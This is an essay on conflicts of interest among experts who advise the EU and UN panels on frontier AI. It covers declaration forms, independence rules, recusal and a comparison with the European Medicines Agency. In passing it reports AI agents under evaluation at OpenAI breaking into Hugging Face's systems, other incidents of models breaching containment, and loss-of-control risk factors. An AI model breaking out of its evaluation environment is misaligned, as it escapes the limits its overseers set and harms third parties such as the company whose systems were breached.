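# Conflicts of interest among experts who advise on frontier AI

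## The panels, and the ties their experts have to AI developers

Public bodies that oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, take advice from panels of outside experts. Some of those experts have ties to developers, the companies that build the models. A developer may have funded an expert's research, hired her to test a model before release, or worked with her on a policy proposal. Such ties can create a conflict of interest, a situation in which an interest may compromise an expert's independent judgement on the matter at hand, or in which others may reasonably think so.

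A panel has to judge a company's model, and some of the people who know that model best learned about it while the company was paying them, or through access that it granted. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), which sought members for the EU's own panel, listed eight areas of expertise, among them adversarial testing of models, developers' internal audits and the protection of model weights from theft. It also required candidates to be independent of every company that provides AI. It is hard to learn how a developer guards its model weights without having worked for or with one. How much this matters depends on whether ties change what experts conclude and whether enough expertise exists without them, both of which remain in dispute.

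### The two panels

The European Commission appointed the 60 members of the EU's AI Act Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026, after an open call, for renewable terms of 24 months. They serve in a personal capacity and represent no employer. The Commission says most of them work in academia. Their main job is to help the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. They advise on which models carry systemic risk and how to evaluate them, and they can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose such a risk. *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the Commission's press release on the appointments, lists industry, engineering and technical auditing among the members' areas of experience.

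The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and a broader, less prescriptive task. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits the panel to non-military AI and provides for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus thematic briefs when the panel sees a need. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the members from more than 2,600 candidates, the Inquirer reported, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Their term runs to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. The co-chairs are the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the EU panel. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to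 Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded. Some members currently work for companies that build AI models, which EU rules would not allow. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce.

Advice used in enforcement needs stricter safeguards than a general scientific assessment, because an error affects a particular company or the people its model might harm. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission can respond to a qualified alert by demanding documents from the provider (EU law's term, wider than "developer"), evaluating the model and requesting measures. It can also designate the model as one with systemic risk, which gives the provider further duties in risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Because an alert may have these consequences,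 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel to approve one. With all 60 seats filled, that is 31 votes, so one biased vote will rarely decide the outcome.

A tied expert has much more influence as one of three drafters than as one of 60 voters. For each task the Commission may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors, and only they may see confidential information that the Commission obtains from a provider at the panel's request. The other 57 members are therefore in a poor position to check the work. The panel already takes part in enforcement. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a notice of 25 November 2026, members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which models had breached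 containment.

The UN panel works mostly from existing research, which other scientists can read and contest, and its reports impose no legal duties on companies. That probably justifies lighter rules, though the contrast is less clear-cut than the founding texts suggest. The panel devoted its first thematic brief to a single incident, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The immediate lesson, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was that somebody had neglected basic cybersecurity practices. Such a finding has no legal force, but it could drive away a company's customers or attract a regulator. Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with OpenAI, each employ a member of the panel, so readers have some reason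 to ask who drafted the brief. Governments also never settled how the panel would adopt its working rules. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels leave such rules, including those on conflicts of interest, to a plenary of member states, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

### Interests, conflicts and independence

An interest is anything that gives an expert a personal reason to prefer one answer to another, whether money, a job or a reputation. Everybody has interests, and one becomes a conflict when it bears on the question in front of the panel. The European Commission's form for EU panel candidates defines a conflict as any situation in which an interest "may compromise or be reasonably perceived to compromise" a person's capacity to act independently and in the public interest. In the form's guidance, the Commission also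 tells candidates that a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict.

Conflicts of interest are usually divided into actual, potential and perceived. An expert whom a developer pays to test its models has an actual conflict if her panel is drafting an opinion on one of those models. If the panel's current work does not concern the developer, her conflict is only potential, but it becomes actual when the developer's model reaches the agenda. If her contract ended years ago and she does not want another, she has a perceived conflict, because a reasonable outsider would still wonder whether the tie affects her judgement, even though it may not.

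Perceived conflicts do damage even where the expert's judgement is sound. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, warns in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that allegations of conflict or bias may undermine a report however competent the panel behind it. In a June 2025 draft of the resolution, the United Nations (2025) encouraged candidates to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". The text that the UN General Assembly adopted two months later made disclosure compulsory, both at nomination and throughout the term, but replaced that phrase with a vaguer reference to interests "that may affect impartiality or independence". A candidate who is sure that an old contract has no effect on her could read the new wording as allowing her to omit it.

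EU law requires independence, impartiality and objectivity, which are three different properties. An expert is independent if nobody with a stake in the answer employs, pays or instructs her. She is impartial if she isn't biased for or against any of the parties, and objective if her conclusion follows from evidence that others could check. Suppose a panel wants to know whether a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. An engineer at the developer who interprets the test results fairly and reports that the model is dangerous is impartial and objective, but not independent. A professor who has never had ties to the developer, but decided against the company before the results came in, is independent but not impartial. His colleague, who has no ties and no grudge but ignores the results and answers from a hunch about what chatbots can do, is independent and impartial, but not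 objective.

Officials can check independence against contracts and payslips, but they can judge the other two only by watching how somebody works. This is presumably why rules on conflicts rely so heavily on independence as a stand-in. Independence itself has two senses. According to *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a report by the Slovak agency SITA, Guterres said that all members of the UN panel would serve independently of any government, company or institution. The report also names the nominees from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so he can only have meant that members take no instructions from their employers. Article 68(4) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, contains a similar ban on instructions, but in EU law independence also means having no job or contract with a provider.

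Interests also differ in what the expert stands to lose. A financial interest involves money or something worth money, such as a fee or a shareholding. An intellectual interest is a stake in an idea, such as a theory the expert is known for or a research agenda she has pursued for fifteen years. The UN panel's brief on the OpenAI incident illustrates the intellectual kind. On its release, Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to loss of control (a state in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system), and that all three had now come together. Experts who gave those warnings have an intellectual interest in seeing them confirmed, while those who spent the same years dismissing them would prefer to attribute the incident to poor security.

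Financial and intellectual interests call for different treatment. An expert can sell shares or end a contract, but she cannot give up her research agenda, and an expert without one would probably not be worth appointing. When several panel members have financial ties to developers, those ties also tend to push them in the same direction. Their intellectual commitments vary more, at least if whoever picks the panel draws on more than one school of thought. However, attachment to a theory may well sway a scientist more than a modest fee would, and it is harder for outsiders to see. The EU form reveals some of these commitments by requiring candidates to list any post, paid or unpaid, in which they "represented interests or defended an opinion" in the panel's field.

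### How the main ties could bend judgement

Developers give research grants to university groups and non-profits. They also give credits for running their models, or access to parts of a model that the public cannot reach, and these are often more valuable than the money. On the EU form, the European Commission counts all of this as research support, which explicitly includes "non-monetary support". Candidates must declare what their research entity has received as well as what they have received themselves, so a professor may have to list a grant that pays for a colleague's students.

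Researchers funded by an AI developer may go easy on it in the hope that it will renew their grants. Access to models may matter more than money. A developer can't take back a grant that a group has already spent, but it can withdraw access at any time, so researchers whose next three papers depend on one company's model have good reason to stay on friendly terms with it. Grants can also affect which questions researchers study. If developers fund work on how outsiders might misuse models, but little on how companies themselves behave, an honest researcher will end up knowing a lot about misuse and her advice will focus on it. That advice may be accurate and still be biased in the developers' favour. No declaration of interests would reveal this bias, because the form lists the grants a researcher received, not the projects that nobody funded. A grant can also bias a researcher against her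 funder's rivals, and might occasionally make her harder on the funder if she is anxious to prove her independence.

**Red-teaming contracts.** Red-teaming is testing a model by trying to make it fail or do harm. Developers hire outside evaluators to do this, who may be firms, non-profits or individual specialists such as virologists. The evaluator gets a fee and access to the model before its release, usually under a confidentiality agreement. An evaluator who wants the next contract has a motive to favour the developer by wording her findings gently, or by accepting a narrow brief and reporting nothing outside it. But evaluators also earn their living from testing, so they gain when regulators believe that models are dangerous enough to need more of it. A panel with many evaluators might therefore be too lenient about a given model while setting testing requirements that are too demanding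 in general.

Testing work also creates a difficulty that has little to do with money. If a member tested a model last spring, and the panel now asks whether its developer tested it properly, she is judging her own work. Public contracts can have the same effect. The European Commission may appoint members of the EU panel to evaluate models on its behalf. Under the implementing regulation, it must then consider whether the appointment could impair a member's independence on a panel task she already has and, if so, give that task to someone else. Confidentiality may also prevent a member from telling the panel a fact she knows that would settle its question.

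Some experts have ties to developers through policy work. They sit on a developer's advisory board, write proposals with its staff, or hold posts at institutes that developers or their investors fund. Experts may receive little or no money for this work, but they gain influence and a platform, and those at institutes receive a salary. Several parts of the EU form cover these ties. Candidates must declare work on a scientific advisory body where they had a vote, and any opinion or testimony they gave for a company or other body in a regulatory, legislative or judicial process.

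An expert who helped to write a developer's safety policy will find it hard to tell a regulator that the policy is inadequate. Long collaboration also produces shared assumptions about which risks matter and what a reasonable rule looks like. These assumptions may affect judgement more than a fee does, because to the expert they feel like knowledge of the subject. It is difficult to predict which way such ties will push an expert's advice. Donors who own part of a developer might favour light rules that protect their investment. But the same donors may have funded an institute because they fear AI, and its staff may then press for strict rules, which could also suit the developer if smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Indirect ties of this kind are already controversial at the UN. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged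 close links between the UN's AI panel and donors who had financed companies it assessed.

Shares are the most obvious of the other ties, because a severe finding can lower their value. Former employees often still have friends at the company, and sometimes stock, but they can also hold a grievance, so they may be too lenient or too harsh. Candidates for the EU panel must also declare relevant interests of their spouse, parents and children. The hope of a future job may be the strongest influence on younger experts, because developers pay so much more than universities. Declarations deal with this badly, since candidates undertake to report changes in their interests, including "upcoming activities", but not jobs they only hope to get.

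### Four positions

People disagree about how a public body should handle experts' ties to AI developers. Some would have experts declare every tie and officials manage each one case by case, using recusal (keeping the expert out of a discussion, drafting task or vote) when the tie is relevant. Others are stricter and want panels to appoint only experts with no current or recent tie to a developer. Supporters of group-level impartiality would judge the panel as a whole and accept some members with ties. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) similarly recommended letting up to three experts with industry ties into each UN working group. Still others think rules about members are too narrow, and that a panel must also protect its funding and evidence. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish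 Its Independence* makes this argument.

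## How the EU panel declares and manages ties

The argument for declaring and managing ties is that a tie matters for some questions and not for others. If a virologist declares that she tested one developer's model last year, officials can keep her out of discussions of that model and still use her knowledge in the rest of the panel's work. Publishing the declaration lets journalists, rival companies and other scientists check the officials' work. When the European Commission sought members for the EU panel in June 2025, it defended publication by arguing that public scrutiny of declared interests was necessary for confidence in the experts' independence.

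Supporters also worry about losing expertise, and so do some of their critics. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for tighter rules on experts who evaluate models, but accepted that experience gained at a provider can be "a genuine asset".

The EU's rules ban a member of the Scientific Panel from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one during her term. Officials deal with other ties case by case, including old contracts, shares and grants to her university. The ban's scope depends on a few words, which the Commission rewrote twice between October 2024 and June 2025.

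### From the AI Act to the call for experts

Under the AI Act's provision on the panel, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, experts must be "able to demonstrate" that they meet every condition of membership, so the burden of proof falls on the candidate. One condition is independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, but Article 68 does not define independence. It also requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest", as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes in its overview of the panel. Managing a conflict means keeping the expert but limiting what she does, while preventing one may mean not appointing her. The Act lets the Commission decide how to balance the two.

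In October 2024, the Commission published draft rules for the panel (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Draft rules for scientific experts to advise on AI rules’ enforcement*). They focused heavily on preventing conflicts. Under Article 10(2), as quoted in ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), experts "shall not have financial or other interests in a provider of AI systems". The selection criteria also included "absence of conflict of interest". Read strictly, the draft would have barred an expert who owned a single share in Microsoft. "Other interests" might also have covered an unpaid advisory post or a long research collaboration.

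The draft was also inconsistent. It barred panel members from having conflicts of interest, but required officials to consider "possible conflicts of interest" when choosing experts for a particular task. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, pointed this out and asked the Commission to keep the ban and delete the reference to possible conflicts.

In the final text, Implementing Regulation 2025/454 of March 2025, the European Commission kept the reference to possible conflicts of interest but dropped their absence from the selection criteria. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, counted conflicts of interest among the sensitive matters on which the final act differed significantly from the draft. Under the new Article 10(2), an expert is independent if she is neither an employee of a provider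 nor in a contractual relationship with one during her term, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The ban no longer covers shares, unpaid posts or grants to an expert's university.

That closing clause is ambiguous. It may limit the ban to jobs and contracts that could affect an expert's judgement, in which case somebody has to decide which ones could. Or it may only explain the ban, which would then cover every job and contract with a provider. In English, a comma before "which" usually signals an explanation, but this one follows a long phrase about the term of office, so the drafters may have added it without considering the difference.

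In its call for experts three months later, the European Commission left out the clause about whether a relationship could affect an expert's judgement. Under the call, a candidate must not be "an employee of, or in a contractual relationship with a provider". The regulation covers only the term of office, but the call also covers the day of the application. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, more than eight months before the Commission appointed the panel. An expert who applied in September, and whose contract with a developer ended in October, would fail the call's test but pass the regulation's.

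It is unclear which test should prevail. The regulation is binding law, but it also requires the Commission to select experts on criteria set out in the call, so a stricter test in the call may be legitimate at the selection stage. After appointment, the regulation's wording probably governs, because it is the basis for the AI Office's power to dismiss a member for lack of independence.

### What a literal reading would exclude

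Taken literally, the call would exclude almost everybody, because the AI Act's definition of a provider includes many more than the companies that build frontier models. *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity*, on springlex.netlify.app, inserts that definition into the text of the rule. It covers any person, public authority or "other body" that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then puts it into service under its own name, even if the system is free.

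A university that builds a chatbot to answer students' questions about enrolment, and runs it under its own name, is a provider under the AI Act. Every professor there is therefore an employee of a provider. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but this doesn't cover an enrolment chatbot. A university hospital with its own diagnostic software would also be a provider, as would a public institute that releases a small language model for anyone to download.

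The ban on contracts is even broader. Anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription has a contract with its developer, and anyone who has accepted the terms of a free account probably does too. A suitable expert on frontier models would normally be expected to have held such an account.

The Commission is very unlikely to have applied the call in this way, because the panel includes many academics and at least one of their universities almost certainly runs an AI system of its own. Officials presumably read the missing clause back into the call and asked whether a given job or contract could affect the candidate's judgement. That reading is sensible, but it leaves the decision to their discretion, and neither the regulation nor the call contains criteria for making it. A law lecturer's judgement of a frontier model does not depend on her university's enrolment chatbot. A computer scientist with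 the same kind of employment contract is a harder case if his laboratory releases a general-purpose model that competes with the developers' models.

### What candidates declare

Candidates submit a declaration of interests with their application, and the Commission rejects applications with an incomplete form. The interests must concern organisations active in the panel's field. The form that the European Commission attached to the call covers the following:

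| Interest | Period | What the candidate must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Past five years | Jobs, consultancy, legal representation and unpaid posts |
| Governance | Past five years | A part in an organisation's internal decisions, or in a scientific advisory body with a vote on its outputs |
| Research support | Past five years | Grants, sponsorship, fellowships and non-monetary support, whether to her or to her research entity |
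| Investments | Current | Holdings above EUR 10,000 in one company, or with 5% or more of its votes |
| Intellectual property | Current | Patents, copyrights and other rights that the panel's work might affect |
| Policy work | Past five years for opinions and testimony; no stated limit for posts | Expert opinions or testimony for an organisation in a regulatory, legislative or judicial process; posts in which she represented interests or defended an opinion |
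| Close family | No stated limit | Known interests of her spouse or registered partner, children and parents that could appear to undermine her independence |
| Anything else | No stated limit | Other facts that could appear to undermine it |

The five-year look-back is long by the standards of the field. For someone who applied in September 2025, it reached back to September 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, so it should cover nearly all the paid testing that developers have commissioned on models of this kind. However, the form has no column for amounts. Unless a consultant volunteers the figure, readers of the published declarations can't tell whether the consultant earned EUR 2,000 from a developer in an afternoon or EUR 200,000 over three years.

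Research support is the least clear heading. The guidance does not explain whether a candidate's "research entity" is her laboratory, her department or her whole university. A professor who takes it to mean her laboratory may have nothing to list, while a colleague who takes it to mean the university may list a dozen grants from technology companies to people he has never met. A journalist who compared their forms would wrongly conclude that only the colleague had ties.

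The threshold for investments applies to each company separately. An expert with EUR 9,000 in each of six AI companies has EUR 54,000 invested in the industry but need not list any of it under that heading. The form also covers only current holdings, so she could sell a much larger stake the day before she signs and not list it. Article 10(3) of the regulation is broader and requires members to declare any interest, whatever its size, that others may reasonably see as compromising. A careful candidate would therefore mention the six holdings under the form's last heading, though one who left them out could say that she had followed the form.

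Experts must declare policy work only if they did it on someone else's behalf. An expert who testified to a parliamentary committee for a company or campaign group must list it, but she need not if the committee invited her and she spoke for herself. The definition of family is also limited. It includes registered partners but not unregistered partners or siblings, so an expert whose brother leads a safety team at a developer would have to decide for herself whether he belonged under "anything else". Such limits are hard to avoid in a usable form, and they matter less if somebody questions the answers afterwards.

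### Review, restrictions and dismissal

AI Office staff compare the application with public information, such as the candidate's publications, to look for conflicts she has not declared. The Commission's departments then decide whether any interest conflicts with the panel's work.

Under the European Commission's guidance for candidates, officials who find a conflict can either refuse to appoint the candidate or appoint her with restrictions. If they refuse, they must tell her the outcome of the assessment. If they appoint her, they may exclude her from certain meetings or from drafting opinions, and they may require her to abstain from discussing an item or voting on it. The choice depends on "the specific circumstances", and the guidance doesn't set out which restrictions apply to which kinds of interest. Two officials could therefore both follow the guidance and treat identical candidates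 with EUR 50,000 in a developer's shares differently, one refusing the candidate and the other appointing her but keeping her away from that developer's models.

The European Commission considers conflicts again when it assigns work. Under Article 7 of the regulation, it chooses members for each task after consulting the Chair, and it weighs expertise, availability, possible conflicts and security concerns. This is arguably the more important check, because keeping an expert with ties off the three-person drafting team removes most of her influence even if she keeps her vote.

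Members may also prepare qualified alerts and other work on their own initiative, but Article 7 doesn't state who checks the ties of those who write the first draft. The panel's Secretariat has a general duty to "identify and manage potential conflicts of interests", which could cover these cases, but only if the Secretariat knows early enough who is writing. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so an expert who prepares an alert on her own initiative does so in her free time or on her employer's time, and some employers have ties too.

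The AI Office provides the Secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The office that receives the panel's advice therefore helps decide who may give it. The AI Office has good reason to be strict, since a developer contesting an enforcement decision will look for conflicts among the experts behind it. But it could also use an old consulting contract as grounds to sideline a member whose advice it found awkward. The regulation does not provide for outside review of these decisions.

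Members must update their declarations before appointment and whenever their circumstances change, but the regulation doesn't require them to renew them every year. At an earlier expert group on AI, the European Commission had the Chair remind members of their duty to report changes at the first meeting of each calendar year. Such reminders can help because a member who starts advising a company in the second year of her term may have forgotten the form she signed before it began.

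Under Article 12, the Secretariat must publish each member's CV and declarations, but it does not have to publish the Commission's assessment of them or any restriction it imposed. A reader can therefore learn that a member consulted for a developer in 2024, but not whether officials considered this a conflict or restricted her work because of it. Declarations stay online only while the member serves, and the Commission takes technical steps to keep them out of search results. Someone checking in 2030 who advised on a 2026 decision may find that the relevant declarations are gone. These limits protect the privacy of experts and their relatives, but they weaken the argument that public scrutiny will catch what officials miss.

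If a member breaks the rules on independence or declarations, the AI Office "may take all appropriate measures", including dismissal, but it is not required to act. The Commission fills a vacancy from a reserve list of candidates who met the criteria but did not get a seat, or through a new call if nobody on the list is suitable.

### Recusal and abstention

The regulation leaves the details of recusal to the panel's rules of procedure. The Secretariat proposes these rules, and the panel adopts them by a simple majority of its members, with the Secretariat's agreement. The rules must put the principles of independence into practice and regulate voting, and the Commission must publish them. The Commission last updated its page on the panel on 5 November 2026, five months after the appointments. The page links to the members' biographies and declarations of interests and reports that they nominated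 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as Chair, but it doesn't mention any rules of procedure.

By then the panel was already working on particular companies. After a special meeting on 9 October, it contributed to the AI Office's questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to state, among other things, whether the incidents had affected the EU and what they had changed since. On 23 November the AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions and invited them to propose topics for future work. The European Commission's notice about these events contains nothing about recusal, so readers cannot tell whether members with ties to OpenAI or Anthropic helped with the questions or stepped aside.

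That omission is weak evidence, since a short news item would probably leave out such details even if officials had applied every rule. Recusal is also poorly suited to this kind of work. An expert can steer an inquiry by suggesting one question over another, or by proposing that the panel spend its spring on cyber risks instead of developers' internal controls. Neither suggestion involves a vote, and she may not think of her tie when she makes it.

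For decisions that involve a vote, the regulation sets thresholds as a share of all members, not of votes cast. At least a third of members must authorise a rapporteur to ask the AI Office for information from a provider, and at least a simple majority must approve a qualified alert. A recused member still counts towards the total, so recusal has the same effect as a vote against. This favours the company under examination, because the experts with ties to it are the ones who step aside. The panel may add "more specific procedures" for alerts, but it probably could not use them to lower the minimum the regulation sets.

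The opposite happens under a silence procedure, which the regulation also permits. A text usually passes unless somebody objects before a deadline, so a recused member who stays silent, as she should, helps it to pass. The rules of procedure could fix this by leaving recused members out of the count, at least for decisions where the regulation sets no threshold.

### Three invented experts

Ines, a biosecurity specialist, tested a developer's model for dangerous knowledge under a contract that ended in early December 2025, six months before the Commission appointed the panel. She qualifies under the regulation, because its ban applies only during her term, but not under the call, because her contract was still running when applications closed in September. If the contract had ended in August, she would have passed both tests, even though nothing else about her relationship with the developer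 would have been different.

Ines must list the contract as consultancy. Her confidentiality agreement with the developer may bind her for years, so on a literal reading she is still in a contractual relationship with it. The rules do not resolve this. If officials treat the agreement as harmless, they will probably appoint her and keep her away from that developer's models, though no rule requires them to or sets an end date for the restriction.

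Separate rules apply if the Commission wants Ines to evaluate a model on its behalf. They are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July. The Commission may appoint panel members to this work without a further call. It must take into account any contract with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, so Ines's testing work would count until December 2026, but it doesn't have to reject her because of it. The provider whose model she is to evaluate may also object to her in writing, a right that the panel's own rules don't give providers.

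Pavel is a professor whose university holds a large research grant from a developer. The ban probably doesn't apply to him, because he is not a party to the grant agreement and the developer doesn't employ him. He must declare the grant if the university is his "research entity", but he need not state what it pays for. His form could therefore contain the same entry whether the money funds a robotics laboratory in another faculty, which would concern few people, or three of his own doctoral students, which would give him a strong reason to keep the developer happy.

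Whether the ban applies to Pavel could also depend on who accepts a developer's terms. Developers often ask researchers to accept terms before they receive free computing credits or special access to a model. Pavel has no contract if his university accepts the terms, but he has one if he accepts them himself. Whether he may sit on the panel then depends on whether the contract "could affect" his judgement. It plainly could for a researcher whose next paper needs that access, but officials who applied this test consistently would exclude from the panel many of the academics who study frontier models first-hand.

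Marta has the strongest tie of the three, but the rules barely cover it. She works for a non-profit that tests models, and one developer pays for a third of its budget. Her contract is with the non-profit, and only the non-profit has a contract with the developer, so she passes the tests in both the regulation and the call. If her employer also offered an AI-based testing tool under its own name, it would itself be a provider, and she would fail the call's test for a reason unrelated to the developer. On the form she must name her employer, but not her employer's clients. The heading on research support might cover the developer's payments, although a fee for testing isn't obviously "support". If it doesn't, the developer's name will appear only if Marta chooses to mention it.

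The rules for evaluators also treat her case oddly. Officials must consider shared "ownership, governance, management, personnel, or resources", which suggests that an organisation can be an expert. If the Commission hired Marta's employer to evaluate a model, the employer's contract with the developer would count, but it might not if the Commission hired Marta herself from the panel. The Future of Life Institute had criticised the draft rules for overlooking "institutional dependencies", research funding, access to computing and seats on advisory boards, and for not requiring evaluators to declare their interests. The Commission added that requirement to the final text, but it kept the criterion of contractual relationships and did not add the other ties the institute had listed. It also did not adopt the institute's proposal that evaluators wait 12 months before taking a job with a provider.

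### How the European Medicines Agency does it

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, has run a system for declaring and managing experts' ties for much longer than the AI panel, and on a larger scale. It had 5,276 registered experts at the end of 2025, according to its annual report on independence, *2025* (2026). As on the AI panel, staff of the body that receives the advice decide who may give it, but EMA staff have much less discretion.

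Each declaration automatically receives an interest level (none, indirect or direct) according to published criteria. The agency's secretariat then checks the declaration again for each procedure the expert might join. It considers what the interest is, when it arose and what the expert would be doing. Annexes to the policy set out the resulting restriction. An expert may lose access to procedures on one product, on every product for the same disease, or on everything from one company. Some interests exclude an expert from all of the agency's work.

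All three invented experts would get clearer answers under an equivalent system for AI. Past consultancy leads to three years of restrictions at the EMA, so Ines would know when hers ended. Pavel's grant would count as an indirect interest, because the agency puts funding to an expert's institution in that category. The agency's rules also cover something close to Marta's tie. They treat work on a product at a research organisation as a direct interest if the organisation has an agreement with a company about that product.

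Since May 2025 the EMA has also required its experts to declare any current post at a research organisation as an indirect interest. The number of experts with indirect interests rose from 403 in 2024 to 971 in 2025, mainly because of this change, but very few of them faced restrictions, because universities and hospitals rarely apply to the agency for approval of a medicine. The agency records the affiliation and acts on it only when the university has a stake in the case. The same approach would let the professor at the university with the enrolment chatbot join the AI panel with her employer declared as a provider.

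The EMA discloses more about its experts than the AI panel does. It publishes their declarations and CVs, the interest level it assigned to each declaration, and the minutes of its main scientific committees, which record who faced restrictions at each meeting. Outsiders can therefore check whether an expert they think should have left the room did so. The AI Act requires only the declarations to be published, but it does not prevent the Commission from publishing the rest.

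The EMA also checks declarations for errors. Its experts renew their declarations every year. In 2025 its staff compared the declarations of 934 new experts with their CVs and found errors in 46, or about 5%. Fifteen of the 46 had left out recent jobs, consultancy or clinical research for a company, although their CVs listed the work. A later check of 225 randomly selected members produced 23 findings, most of them inconsistencies between documents. According to the agency, none of these findings had led to an expert with a competing interest wrongly taking part in a meeting or agenda item.

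That result is reassuring, but the agency was checking its own work, and comparing forms with CVs cannot reveal an interest that an expert left off both. The agency also investigated two experts who had failed to declare interests incompatible with their work for it. One had financial interests, and the other was consulting for a drug company at the time. The agency concluded that neither omission was deliberate or grossly negligent. The first expert disposed of the interests, and the second stopped working for the agency. If the AI panel's 60 members made errors at about the same rate as the agency's new experts, about three declarations would be wrong.

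The rules on future jobs also differ. An EMA committee member who intends to work for a company must tell the agency immediately, even without a job offer, and the agency then restricts the member's work. Two members reported such plans in 2025, and the agency immediately barred both from all its activities. The regulation on the AI panel has no comparable rule about intentions and sets no automatic consequence.

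Officials write the rules for some advisory bodies, but member governments decide them at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The European Medicines Agency's Management Board approved the agency's current policy. The AI panel's members vote on their own rules of procedure but need the Secretariat's consent.

Strict restrictions are easier for the EMA to apply because it has thousands of experts. When an expert on one disease has a competing interest, the agency says it actively searches for a replacement among the others. The AI panel has only 60 seats, spread over eight areas of expertise. If officials keep two specialists in model-weight security away from a case, the panel may have nobody left who can do the work.

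## The case for excluding every expert with a tie

Managing a tie works only if an official sees that, for example, an old contract bears on next week's agenda, or the expert admits that it does. Supporters of exclusion expect officials and experts to fail at this fairly often, so they would rather not appoint people with ties.

In September 2024, a month before the European Commission published its draft rules for the EU panel, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued for excluding every expert with a tie. Its letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), quotes David Michaels, an epidemiologist who ran the US workplace safety regulator from 2009 to 2017: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

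In *Testimony of Professor David Michaels*, Michaels (2021) told a subcommittee of the US Congress that disclosure comes too late because a conflict shapes the research itself. Studies that a company pays for tend to favour the company, a pattern called the funding effect. He gave the example of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals whose makers hired consulting firms to make the chemicals look safe. He said such firms mostly disclose their conflicts but still produce the conclusions their clients want.

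The case for excluding experts with ties is arguably stronger for panels than for studies. Readers who learn that a company paid for a study can discount it, but they can't discount one member's contribution to a panel's opinion, because the published text doesn't show which sentences that member argued for or which he talked his colleagues out of.

A professor with a research grant is very different from a firm that sells favourable conclusions. In the Center for American Progress' *Interview with David Michaels on Doubt Is Their Product*, Michaels accepts that most scientists who work for industry are honest. He would still bar those with financial conflicts from government advisory panels, because "the interpretation has to be done by scientists who don't have a financial interest". Companies could still do their own studies, provided they opened their data and methods when the results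 affected public policy. His concern is financial conflicts, but ICCL went further and urged the Commission to avoid "any appearance" of a conflict.

ICCL also gave a reason specific to AI, writing that providers have spent years setting up think tanks and capturing academia to influence regulators indirectly. An official who reviews experts one at a time could approve each of them and still end up with a panel that sees AI much as the companies do. Exclusion only partly solves that problem, because a professor who has never taken a developer's money would pass the strictest test but may have learned the subject from colleagues who have taken it.

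In the letter, ICCL also quoted Jonathan Kanter, then a US Assistant Attorney General, who had said that in several fields it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". Yet ICCL assured the Commission that an excellent and impartial panel would not be difficult to find. These claims are in tension, though both can be true if Europe is different. ICCL thought it was, because the Commission and member states fund the best academics themselves. But ICCL did not count how many of those academics are free of ties, so the letter does not establish that there are enough of them.

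### ICCL's reading of the draft rules

ICCL argued that the October 2024 draft was inconsistent because, if the Commission appoints only people without conflicts, there are no conflicts to consider when choosing who drafts an opinion. A rule for handling conflicts at that stage is then either useless or an admission that the Commission expects to appoint people who fail its own test. In its November 2024 submission, ICCL therefore also wanted the regulation to state that a candidate whose declaration shows a conflict is ineligible.

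The argument works for conflicts that exist on the day of appointment but is weaker for those that arise later. A member with no conflict in June may have one by October because her husband has joined a developer, and a check before each task would catch it. ICCL could reply that she should then resign. That would be consistent, but members' seats on the panel would then depend on their relatives' careers.

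The AI Act is a bigger obstacle because it requires the AI Office to manage conflicts as well as prevent them. In its letter, ICCL called active management "impossible" in a field where companies have so much influence. That may be a fair criticism of the Act, but the Commission could not omit the duty to manage conflicts from an implementing regulation.

Even ICCL's amendment would have left officials with some discretion. It would have disqualified candidates for declared conflicts, not for declared interests, so officials would still have had to decide which interests were conflicts. To avoid that, the Commission would have to list the disqualifying ties in advance.

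### The Hopveus case

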